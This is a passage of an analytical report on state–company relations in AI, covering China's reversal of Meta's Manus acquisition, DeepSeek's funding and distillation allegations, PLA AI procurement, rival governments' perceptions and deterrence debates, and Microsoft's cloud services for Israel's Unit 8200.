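The Chinese startup Butterfly Effect made Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little human input. According to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, the company raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, closed its Chinese offices in July, and moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators. Meta bought it in December for more than $2 billion. In March 2026 regulators summoned the two founders to Beijing and later barred them from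 leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the sale.

Commentators doubted that the order would work. AsiaOne's *Meta pokes holes in China's great AI firewall* noted that officials had little leverage over Meta because its apps do not operate in China. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cited a person briefed on the order, who told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning against similar deals. However, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced in August that it was becoming independent again. The company had moved its offices and legal home, but its founders still went to Beijing when summoned.

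The case counts against the one-actor model for 2025, when a company could move to Singapore and sell itself to Meta before officials reacted. It also shows how quickly officials can close such a gap. They went on to tighten control over companies that had not tried to leave:

- **Capital.** Regulators told the AI startups Moonshot and StepFun to reject American investment unless the government approved it, according to The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*. They told ByteDance not to let shareholders sell to American investors without clearance.
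- **Travel.** Leading AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval to go abroad, as The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, whatever their rank. In September the approval rule reached the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays Bloomberg.
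- **Exit bans.** Rules in force since 15 September let the authorities stop people from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological security". AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who warned that officials can easily adjust such vague terms.

These measures may also hurt the state by prompting engineers who want an international career to go abroad earlier, before anyone considers them important enough to keep.

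### DeepSeek, its investors and its regulator

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with a cheap model, R1, that performed nearly as well as the best American models. Singh and Reuel cite reports that its models run in hundreds of products and government services, and in surveillance systems that report to the security services.

When DeepSeek first took outside money, in 2026, its founder Liang Wenfeng set the terms. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that he put in about $3 billion himself and made most other investors buy into a partnership he manages, with their money locked in for five years. The government's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund had at one point planned to lead the round, but it invested about $150 million, which buys 0.3% of the company at a $50 billion valuation. However, The Paypers'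 *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, relaying Reuters, reports that the fund was the only outside investor with voting rights and the only one free to sell.

A fund with 0.3% cannot outvote a founder who held nearly 90% before the round, so Liang appears to have kept control of ordinary business decisions. State investment then grew in a second round of nearly $16 billion, which included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

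In September 2026 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was scrutinizing DeepSeek because of a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The report alleged that seven Chinese AI companies had used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Using such answers to train another model is known as distillation. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the alleged total at roughly 190 million exchanges, with more than 151 million by Alibaba, about 23 million by Moonshot, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days. Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers.

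Some of those customers worked for the state. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* describes engineers building a case-management system for a city police force. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek forwarded their requests to Claude, including data for comparing a person's movements with police records and national identity numbers. Moonshot allegedly sent footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, some of them near military facilities. The regulator summoned all seven companies and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* and later coverage.

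Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented when the investigation became public. If the allegations are true, the police asked a Chinese company for help, and the company handed the police's data to an American rival to save itself work or improve its models. This is the principal-agent problem from the earlier example of the ministry and the chatbot, because only DeepSeek could see where the requests went. The regulator is reportedly investigating the leak and not the tracking, so the person whose movements the police were checking has nothing to gain from the dispute.

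### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

*Military-civil fusion* is China's policy of using civilian companies and universities to modernise the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and letting them compete with state-owned arms makers. Deng Xiaoping introduced an earlier policy in 1978 that encouraged military factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao launched the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence programme. Foreign critics often take it to mean that every Chinese technology company works for the army.

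*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines how far civilian suppliers have entered China's military AI market. The researchers collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. They found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract. They then examined the 338 that had won two or more, after counting subsidiaries with their parent companies, and sorted them by their stated ownership.

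| Type of supplier | Number | Total value of contracts | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The last group won 764 contracts, more than either of the others, but state-owned enterprises took about 63% of the money. The largest winner was China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, with 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital was the only company without reported state ownership to win 20 or more contracts. It is an offshoot of the speech recognition company iFlytek, which helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. A few newcomers sell complete weapons. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former state aircraft designer, supplied the PLA Rocket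 Force with a combat drone, and two provincial governments have invested in it.

The figures leave out classified contracts and cover a tiny part of China's military spending. More than a quarter of the notices don't state the contract's value. The ownership categories depend on what companies disclose, and McFaul and colleagues think many supposedly private suppliers have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The data therefore give a better picture of the PLA's open market than of its most sensitive work.

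The PLA appears to have many suppliers to choose from in that market. At least 3,789 organisations bid, and the three types of supplier won about the same share of the contracts they bid for, 61% to 63%, although the notices list only the best three bids. A company could probably decline to bid without much consequence, but its refusal would barely affect the PLA. By the replacement test, the PLA and its suppliers are close to being a single actor.

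### Rival companies, rival cities and open models

China's AI companies compete hard with one another. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model at a very low price, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices within weeks. A planner running these companies as one enterprise would have little reason to start a price war between them, though a government that wanted AI to spread quickly might welcome the result.

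Local governments also have their own aims. Provinces and cities subsidise AI companies and data centres because they want the investment, and in July 2025 Xi complained publicly that they were all rushing into the same industries, naming AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Local officials have also misused shared systems. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou assigned red Covid health codes to 1,317 people, most of whom were trying to recover savings frozen in rural banks. The red codes kept them from travelling to protest. After a public outcry the city punished five officials, a rare case of redress that came about because people could see the colour of their own codes.

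The clearest conflict of interest between the companies and the Party-state in 2026 is over *open-weight* models, whose files anyone may download and run. DeepSeek and others publish theirs partly to win users abroad, and Liang has promised investors to continue. In July officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October two ministries published a draft list of controlled technologies. It could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The draft would also ban exports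 of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

The refusal test is harder to apply to a company that publishes its model's weights, because it can no longer refuse the model to anyone, including the army. The army can download the files without a contract that McFaul and colleagues could count. Military use of an open model doesn't show that its developer and the state are one actor, since in 2024 Chinese researchers with links to the PLA built a military tool on Llama, the open model of the American company Meta.

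### Party-state capitalism and its critics

The best-known attempt to describe the whole system is *Party-state capitalism in China*, by Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai. Economists had long called China's model state capitalism, in which the state owns companies and steers markets to promote growth. The paper argues that the Communist Party's political survival now takes precedence over development, and that officials increasingly use Party power to discipline private capital. Officials expect entrepreneurs, and foreign companies operating in China, to follow the Party line. On this account, officials value control more than ownership, which explains why a 1% stake can be worth having. *China's Political Economy and International Backlash* (Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, 2022) connects this change to foreign governments' suspicion of Chinese companies.

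Party-state capitalism differs from the one-actor model because the Party disciplines companies, which it would not need to do if they already shared its aims. In this account, companies that matter little to the Party, such as small manufacturers and service businesses, also remain private in a meaningful sense.

Critics have questioned how far the change goes. Tianlei Huang and Nicolas Véron, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, found that private companies' share of the market value of China's largest listed companies rose steeply during Xi's first decade in power, though it fell after the crackdown that began with Ant. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains that crackdown as part of a cycle in which regulators hold back while the leadership favours growth, then compete to look tough once it signals displeasure, and go further than anyone planned until the leadership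 has to calm them down. Xi's meeting with technology executives in February 2025, which Ma and Liang both attended, fits this cycle. It also fits party-state capitalism, since a Party that wanted loyal companies would reward them too. Zhang's explanation accounts for the timing and severity of the crackdown better than party-state capitalism does, but is weaker on why the Party kept its board seats afterwards.

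### Which model fits which decision

The choice of model depends mostly on whether a company can act before officials do.

| Decision | Could the company refuse officials? | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Handing data to an intelligence agency | Probably not | One-actor |
| Censoring a chatbot in China | No, but it does the filtering itself | Principal-agent |
| Handling government customers' data | No, but it can cheat unseen | Principal-agent |
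| Selling AI to the army | Often, but others would bid | One-actor for what the army gets, coalition for any one supplier |
| Setting prices and ordinary investor terms | Largely | Coalition |
| Publishing a model's weights abroad | So far, yes | Coalition |
| Moving abroad or selling to a foreign buyer | Only by leaving first, and Manus had to come back | Principal-agent |

The evidence for the first row is the weakest, because requests from intelligence agencies are secret and a refusal would be too. The row on publishing weights is likely to change first, since the October draft would require official permission for some releases.

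In judging the danger of powerful AI, how quickly the state can intervene in a company matters as much as how much control it has now. Regulators halted Ant's listing ten days after Ma's speech. They took four months to order the Manus sale undone, and the company announced its return to independence more than three months after that. A model's weights can spread around the world within hours of release, so officials who want to prevent that have to act before the release.

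## How rival governments read each other's AI companies

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind was a London company owned by Google's American parent company, Alphabet, and had not built AlphaGo for any army. Chinese military researchers still drew conclusions from the win about the power of the American state.

### AlphaGo in Chinese military writing

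In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, Xiao studied the reaction to the AlphaGo match in more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Because interest in AI was growing anyway, Xiao used the synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened without the match. This method takes several data series that an event should not have affected and weights them so that their average closely follows the affected series up to the event. Any gap that opens afterwards is treated as the event's effect. Xiao found that the PLA published significantly more on military AI because of AlphaGo, and calls AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

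The method cannot separate AlphaGo's effect from that of anything else that raised the PLA's interest in AI at about the same time. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset strategy, an attempt to widen its technological lead over China and Russia. Some of the increase may have been a response to that strategy.

A rise in publications also can't show what Chinese officers thought about DeepMind's relationship with Washington, so Xiao relied on a qualitative reading of the texts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, quotes Xiao's conclusion that these researchers saw private firms' capabilities as "an extension of state capabilities".

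That could mean the researchers thought AlphaGo showed how good American AI was, which was a sensible inference even if DeepMind would never have worked for the Pentagon. It could also mean they thought the US government could use DeepMind's abilities as its own. Only the second belief treats the company and the government as one actor. Xiao also writes that the Chinese military took DeepMind's capabilities as a sign of American AI power, which is closer to the first belief.

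There was evidence against the second belief at the time. DeepMind published its methods, and in 2017 it took AlphaGo to Wuzhen, in China, to play the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Lawfare reported that the organisers presented the event as a chance to explore the mysteries of Go. A government that controlled DeepMind and valued its work for war would hardly have allowed this. The PLA benefited from the openness. According to *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), the PLA saw AlphaGo's victory as evidence that AI could matter for wargaming, and its AlphaWar simulation drew on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II.

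Chinese writers' interest in American AI was not driven only by fear. In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Zeng (2025) analysed 140 Chinese academic articles and found considerable admiration for American leadership, and more interest in catching up with the United States than in overtaking it.

### Decisive strategic advantage and preventive attack

The mistake about DeepMind did little harm in 2016, but a similar one could be very dangerous if a government believed that a foreign company was about to build something that threatened its survival.

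A *decisive strategic advantage* is the ability to get one's way through every form of power, military or otherwise, and to keep that ability indefinitely. Some writers think the first country with AI far better than people at most cognitive work could gain one by designing new weapons or by disabling its rivals' defences through cyberattacks. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible. The leading country would have to reduce the damage it expected from retaliation to a tolerable level, and a few surviving nuclear submarines could prevent that. But they worry that rivals might act merely because they fear the leading country will gain such an advantage.

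A state launches a *preventive attack* because it expects to be weaker later. A promise from the rising power is unlikely to stop the attack, since nothing would hold that power to its promise once it had the advantage. In a simple model in their appendix, Patell and Guest let *c* be the rival's loss from a war now, *V* the rival's loss if the leading state used its advantage against it, and *p* the probability that a leading state which is restrained today turns aggressive. The rival holds back only if *pV* is no greater than *c*. If *V* is 100 and *c* is 10, it attacks once *p* rises above 10%.

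The model contains two states and no companies, but adding a company shows how treating it and its government as one actor changes the rival's estimate of the risk. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 16% chance that the American government would want to use the advantage, and a 50% chance that the company holding the technology would go along. The rival then puts the risk at 8% and holds back. If it treated the government and the company as one actor, it would ignore the company's choice, put the risk at 16%, and attack.

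Competition between companies removes most of this protection. If three companies have the technology and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one agrees is 87.5%. The risk to a rival is then 14%, and it would still attack even if it understood American companies perfectly. If a company could use the advantage without its government, its independence would add to the rival's risk.

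### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that no great power would stand by while another approached dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, at the time. They propose a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which no state tries to gain such dominance because each knows its rivals would sabotage the project.

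A rival's intelligence agencies would first spy on a project, then covertly sabotage its training runs using insiders or hackers. If that failed, the rival could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not advocate attacks, but they think states will be tempted to make them. They suggest ways to keep the situation stable, such as agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance, building data centres far from cities, and separating dangerous projects from the computers that run consumer services.

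Rival governments may target private AI projects as well as state ones. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss both spying on AI companies and "AI Manhattan Projects" that corporations pay for. A rival's response depends on whether it believes a project poses an unacceptable risk, and it can believe this regardless of the company's relationship with its own government.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage threatens military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway. This prediction may be right, though Patell and Guest put Hendrycks at the high end of a very wide range of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is. The reply is weaker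 as a defence of the deterrence regime as a policy.

Private ownership of AI companies adds a difficulty that nuclear deterrence never had. A threat deters only if its target can comply, and governments own their missiles. If Beijing threatens Washington over an OpenAI data centre, Washington can comply only if it has the power to stop OpenAI. The threat therefore gives Washington a strong reason to acquire that power. If it does, Beijing's belief that Washington and OpenAI are one actor becomes much more accurate.

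### Why Patell and Guest look to Washington

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show *restraint*, meaning that it would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if it had the means. Most of their proposals concern the government, and they give three replies to the objection that companies are the ones building powerful AI.

One reply is *procurement*. The government can buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent of it, as it has long bought aircraft and missiles. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. This is the best supported of the three replies because such purchases have already happened. It doesn't require treating the government and the companies as one actor, since a seller can attach conditions, as Anthropic later tried to do.

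Closer ties between a company and its government may also come later. This is a forecast, but a preventive attack depends on a forecast too. A Chinese planner who establishes that an American company is independent today has learned little about who will control its best model in three years, because the company can't promise what a future president will demand of it. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem with the government's own intentions, which they call *type shift*. Leaders change, and the same leaders may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

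The last reply is that rivals may *mistakenly believe* that the ties are already close, and here Patell and Guest cite AlphaGo. This reply holds even if American companies are and remain entirely separate from the government, because rivals act on what they believe.

It also creates a problem for some of their own remedies. Measures such as giving Congress more say over first strikes bind only the government, but they also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. If Washington ordered companies to add such a clause, it would reassure Beijing about American intentions but also show that it can tell American companies what their models must do. If the companies added the clause voluntarily, they could also remove it.

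### What independence is worth under attack

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres that serve military AI to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. An adversary could attack the data centres physically, through cyberattacks, or through their suppliers, and could stir up local opposition to the power and water projects the centres need. Because the same AI agents can serve both an army and a pharmaceutical company, some operations might target the civilian economy.

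*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) asks whether AI companies and their scientists are lawful targets in wartime if their AI supports the fighting. Under the law of war, a building's status depends mainly on how it is used and much less on who owns it. A commercial data centre can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Its engineers remain civilians, whom an enemy may not target unless they take a direct part in hostilities, though they could die in a lawful attack on the building. A company that refused military work would have a good legal claim to protection, but it would also have to persuade an enemy that the refusal was genuine. The enemy may already have concluded that all American AI belongs to the American state.

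A government can be drawn into a conflict over an AI project it never approved. Under international law, a private company's conduct generally counts as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, a test similar to the American state-action doctrine. But a rival's intelligence agency can recommend sabotage without applying that test. Suppose an American company started a very large training run without telling Washington, and a rival destroyed the data centre. The president would have to decide whether to treat the attack as an act of war. If Washington retaliated, the project would look from abroad like the government's own.

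### What could make separation credible

Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), examines how governments judge whether foreign technology is civilian or military. For a company, they look at how often it sells to the military and how much influence the state has over it, for example through ownership. For a country, they look at how closely its civilian and military industries are integrated and how far private business is subordinate to the state.

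Governments have a practical reason to judge a country as a whole. If Washington blocks sales to one Chinese buyer, the buyer can place the same orders through a new firm, and checking who uses the goods is slow and expensive. From the 1990s the United States approved exports to China for civilian use and denied those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. Kot argues that this distinction became harder to maintain as the state, business and the army became less separate. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced computing chips to China as a whole.

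Kot cautions that the argument rests on one case. Kot also observes that Washington worries less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's technological rise, which shows that technology alone doesn't determine what governments fear. But the example may also show that governments fear rivals and trust friends, however their companies are organised. If so, keeping American companies separate from the state would reassure Beijing less than Kot's account implies.

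Americans tend to see a separation between government and companies only at home. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes China and Russia as making "no distinction between private and public industry", while the United States must mostly attract companies it cannot compel. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, claims that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". The Party has far more power over companies than Washington does, but most of the repeat suppliers that McFaul and colleagues found in the PLA's open market reported no state ownership. Kot cites scholarship finding that public and private institutions are more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in Chinese, and that China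 has treated the American system as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s.

Still, a Chinese analyst can see American companies refuse their government. Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, in 2018 after its employees protested, and Anthropic took its dispute with the Pentagon to court. Such refusals cost the companies money, so they are better evidence of independence than a press release. A government could in theory stage one to make a rival less wary, but it would also have to fool the company's staff, the judges and the newspapers.

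Foreign observers see refusals of this kind more easily than cooperation, however, because the refusals are public and much of the cooperation is classified. AT&T's help to the NSA, for example, stayed secret for years. Kot also notes that American AI companies have moved from rejecting defence work to embracing it, and foreigners can see that shift as easily as they see the refusals. And a rival deciding whether to attack cares less about which company refused than about whether the Pentagon got the technology from another.

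A quarrel between a government and a company can also suggest either that the company is independent or that the government controls it. Many Americans took Beijing's decisions to halt Ant's listing, fine Alibaba and order Meta to give up Manus as proof that the Party controls Chinese companies. A Chinese analyst who watches the Pentagon penalise Anthropic could reach the same conclusion about the United States. The analyst would learn more from what happens after the penalty, especially whether a court lifts it and whether the government then goes without what it wanted from the company.

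Physical arrangements depend less on how outsiders interpret such quarrels. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. This would work whether or not Beijing believed that American companies were independent, provided the chips left at home were not enough to break the promise with. They consider such a step far outside current policy. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a more modest step, separating dangerous projects from consumer services, which would give a rival a reason to leave a company's ordinary business alone. But the rival would probably want to inspect the data centres to confirm the separation, and a company might not want to admit inspectors from a country whose own AI companies compete with it.

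## Microsoft and Israel's military intelligence, 2025

A government has legal power over companies in its territory, as the Yahoo and Ant cases show. Israel had much less power over Microsoft, an American company that sold cloud services to the Israeli army under contract. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, most of them citizens of neither country, stood to lose most from the arrangement.

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a joint investigation into the unit's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The Guardian's version, *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), reported that the unit stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure each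 day. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

### What the documents showed and what sources alleged

The documents mostly concern the business relationship. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and Nadella called the partnership "critical" for Microsoft. Engineers from both sides then worked together daily on a separate, customised area of Azure. In 2023 Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. By July 2025 its servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units bought Microsoft's cloud services,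 and the documents don't show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. They also don't appear to state the project's ultimate goal.

The investigation relied on unnamed sources for what the files contained and how officers used them. They said the aim was to store "a million calls an hour", whereas the unit's own servers had held the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and often to support arrests in the West Bank. One officer described searching the archive for an excuse to arrest someone when there was no good reason to. Several sources also said that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Outsiders cannot check these accounts against particular airstrikes or arrests. The claim that the unit stored calls on Azure is better supported, because Microsoft later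 acted on it.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only 10 minutes of the 2021 meeting, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The army said it followed international law, aimed to counter terrorism, and worked with companies under legally supervised agreements. It later denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. This contradicts Microsoft, which had said in May that it sold cloud and AI services to Israel's defence ministry and in September reported evidence of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

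### Microsoft's two reviews

In May 2025, after an internal review and inquiries by an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed anyone in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. Nine days after the August investigation appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct another review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting and had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services.

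The second review covered Microsoft's accounts, emails and other business records. Neither the company nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy, so the public findings don't confirm what the files contained. Investors overstate what the company said in a shareholder proposal published by the Catholic group IPJC (2026), where they state that Microsoft confirmed in June 2026 that its cloud had stored mass surveillance data. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published that month, repeats the September wording about "elements". Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, and the summary mentions no decision to restore the services.

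Smith thanked the Guardian and said some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access. Part of the difficulty may have been inside the company, and an analyst who treats even Microsoft as a single actor would miss it. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* that senior people at Microsoft worried that some employees of its Israeli subsidiary had not been fully open with headquarters. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists, and the inquiry examined whether staff felt torn between the company and the army. An Israeli security clearance can also stop an employee from telling an American manager what a project is for, and Microsoft has promised to review how it handles such clearances.

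In May 2026 Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli business was leaving. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that several managers from the subsidiary's governance division had also left and that Microsoft France would run the business temporarily. The June summary doesn't mention the departures.

Microsoft still sells software, professional services, cloud services and AI services such as translation to Israel's defence ministry, and still helps Israel with cybersecurity. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) counts at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military.

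### Why Microsoft acted

Employees had been warning about these risks since 2024. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference, and in August protesters held a sit-in in Smith's office. Microsoft dismissed four workers who had taken part in protests. The investors also cite a Bloomberg report that the company asked the FBI to help track the protests, which would mean Microsoft sought the US government's help against its critics while it was investigating a foreign government.

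Earlier press reports, and the concerns they raised among employees and the public, had led to the review that found nothing. The August press investigation led to a new review within days because, as Microsoft acknowledged, it contained additional and precise allegations. But the reporters relied on leaked documents and insiders, so it is hard to separate the effect of the press from that of people inside the company.

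Investors probably mattered less. In July 2025, 60 of them, who together held $80 million in shares, a tiny stake in Microsoft, asked the company to review how it monitored customers who misuse its AI. Their proposal for a report on the company's human rights checks won 26.34% of the vote in December, according to Microsoft's published results, but the company had already disabled the services by then. GeekWire reported that one of the two big firms advising shareholders on how to vote backed the proposal and the other opposed it.

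European law gave Microsoft a financial reason to act. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry noted in an opinion that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and warned that courts might order companies to restrict services to Israel. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, also allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Microsoft was about $11.3 billion. If the Unit 8200 partnership was worth $500 million over five years, a one-in-twenty chance of the maximum fine would have carried an expected cost greater than all of that revenue. Regulators rarely impose fines near the maximum, and Microsoft has cited only its terms of service and its principles to explain the decision. But Globes reported that Microsoft's inquiry was concerned with legal risk in Europe, where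 some of the servers stood.

### Where the data went

The data had left before Microsoft disabled anything. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, alleges that the ministry began moving its files from Europe to Israel the day after the investigation appeared, and that Microsoft made this possible by raising the ministry's data transfer limits. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) quotes Microsoft's reply that customers own their data, that the customer chose to transfer it, and that it "in no way impeded" the investigation. Microsoft also said the customer now stored the data with another provider, which it did not name.

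Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the army planned to move the calls to Amazon Web Services, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent, unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*. In 2021, Amazon and Google won Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud services to Israel's government and army. Israeli officials had feared that employees or shareholders might push a supplier to cut them off. The contract therefore bars both companies from restricting the army's access on their own initiative, even if the army breaks their terms of service, according to The New Arab's *Israel uploaded 3.5m images of Palestinians to Amazon facial recognition system*. Microsoft is not part of Nimbus, so it was freer to refuse the army service.

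If the sources are right about Amazon, Microsoft's refusal led the unit to move the recordings to a company that had signed away its right to refuse. The Pentagon likewise turned to other suppliers after its dispute with Anthropic in 2026. The unit may not have needed a cloud company, since one source said buying its own servers would have been much cheaper. But Sariel had approached Microsoft because he thought the army's servers could not hold so much data. Neither side has said how long the move interrupted the unit's work, if it did.

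Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance* summarises a November 2026 Guardian report on a different set of data, held at Amazon. In early 2024 an Israeli military department uploaded about 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to use with Amazon's facial recognition service, after telling Amazon what it intended. The reporters could not establish whether the army ever used the service in operations in Gaza. Amazon said it could not see what customers did on its cloud, and the army declined to comment.

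### No vote, no contract and no court

Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israel's national elections or in American ones. Microsoft's shareholders and employees had some influence over the company, and Israeli voters had some over the army, but the people on the recordings had no influence over either.

They also had no contract with Microsoft. Its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but those terms are an agreement between Microsoft and the defence ministry, so only Microsoft could enforce them. Microsoft protected the ministry's privacy during its investigation, so it never checked whether the files contained private conversations stored without the speakers' consent.

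A lawsuit would be difficult in any of the countries involved. Israeli law shields the state from damages claims by residents of territory it has declared hostile, including Gaza. West Bank residents can petition Israel's Supreme Court, but few people can prove that a secret archive holds their calls. American and European courts generally treat foreign states as immune from suits over their intelligence work. In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that general corporate decisions made in the United States are not enough to let foreigners sue a company there over abuses abroad.

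The Irish complaint avoids some of these obstacles because the GDPR covers data that a company's European branch processes, wherever the people concerned live. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed it in December 2025 on behalf of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, and of people in the European Union who often communicate with them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it was assessing the complaint, and no decision had been reported by early December 2026. A fine would go to the Irish state, but a finding against Microsoft could help individuals who later claimed compensation.

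### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

The main rules are in articles that the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, adopted in 2001. A state is responsible for its own organs, so Israel is responsible for whatever Unit 8200 did with the recordings. A state is also responsible for a company's conduct if its law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, if it instructs, directs or controls the conduct, or if it later adopts the conduct as its own.

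The threshold for control is high. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels but was not responsible for their abuses, because it lacked effective control of the operations in which they committed them. Buying storage from Microsoft gives Israel far less control over the company than the United States had over the Contras. A lawyer might still argue that engineers who built a system to the unit's specifications were acting on its instructions. Katsoni (2026), in *When Data Retention Kills Civilians*, also allows that storing and processing data may sometimes be an exercise of governmental authority.

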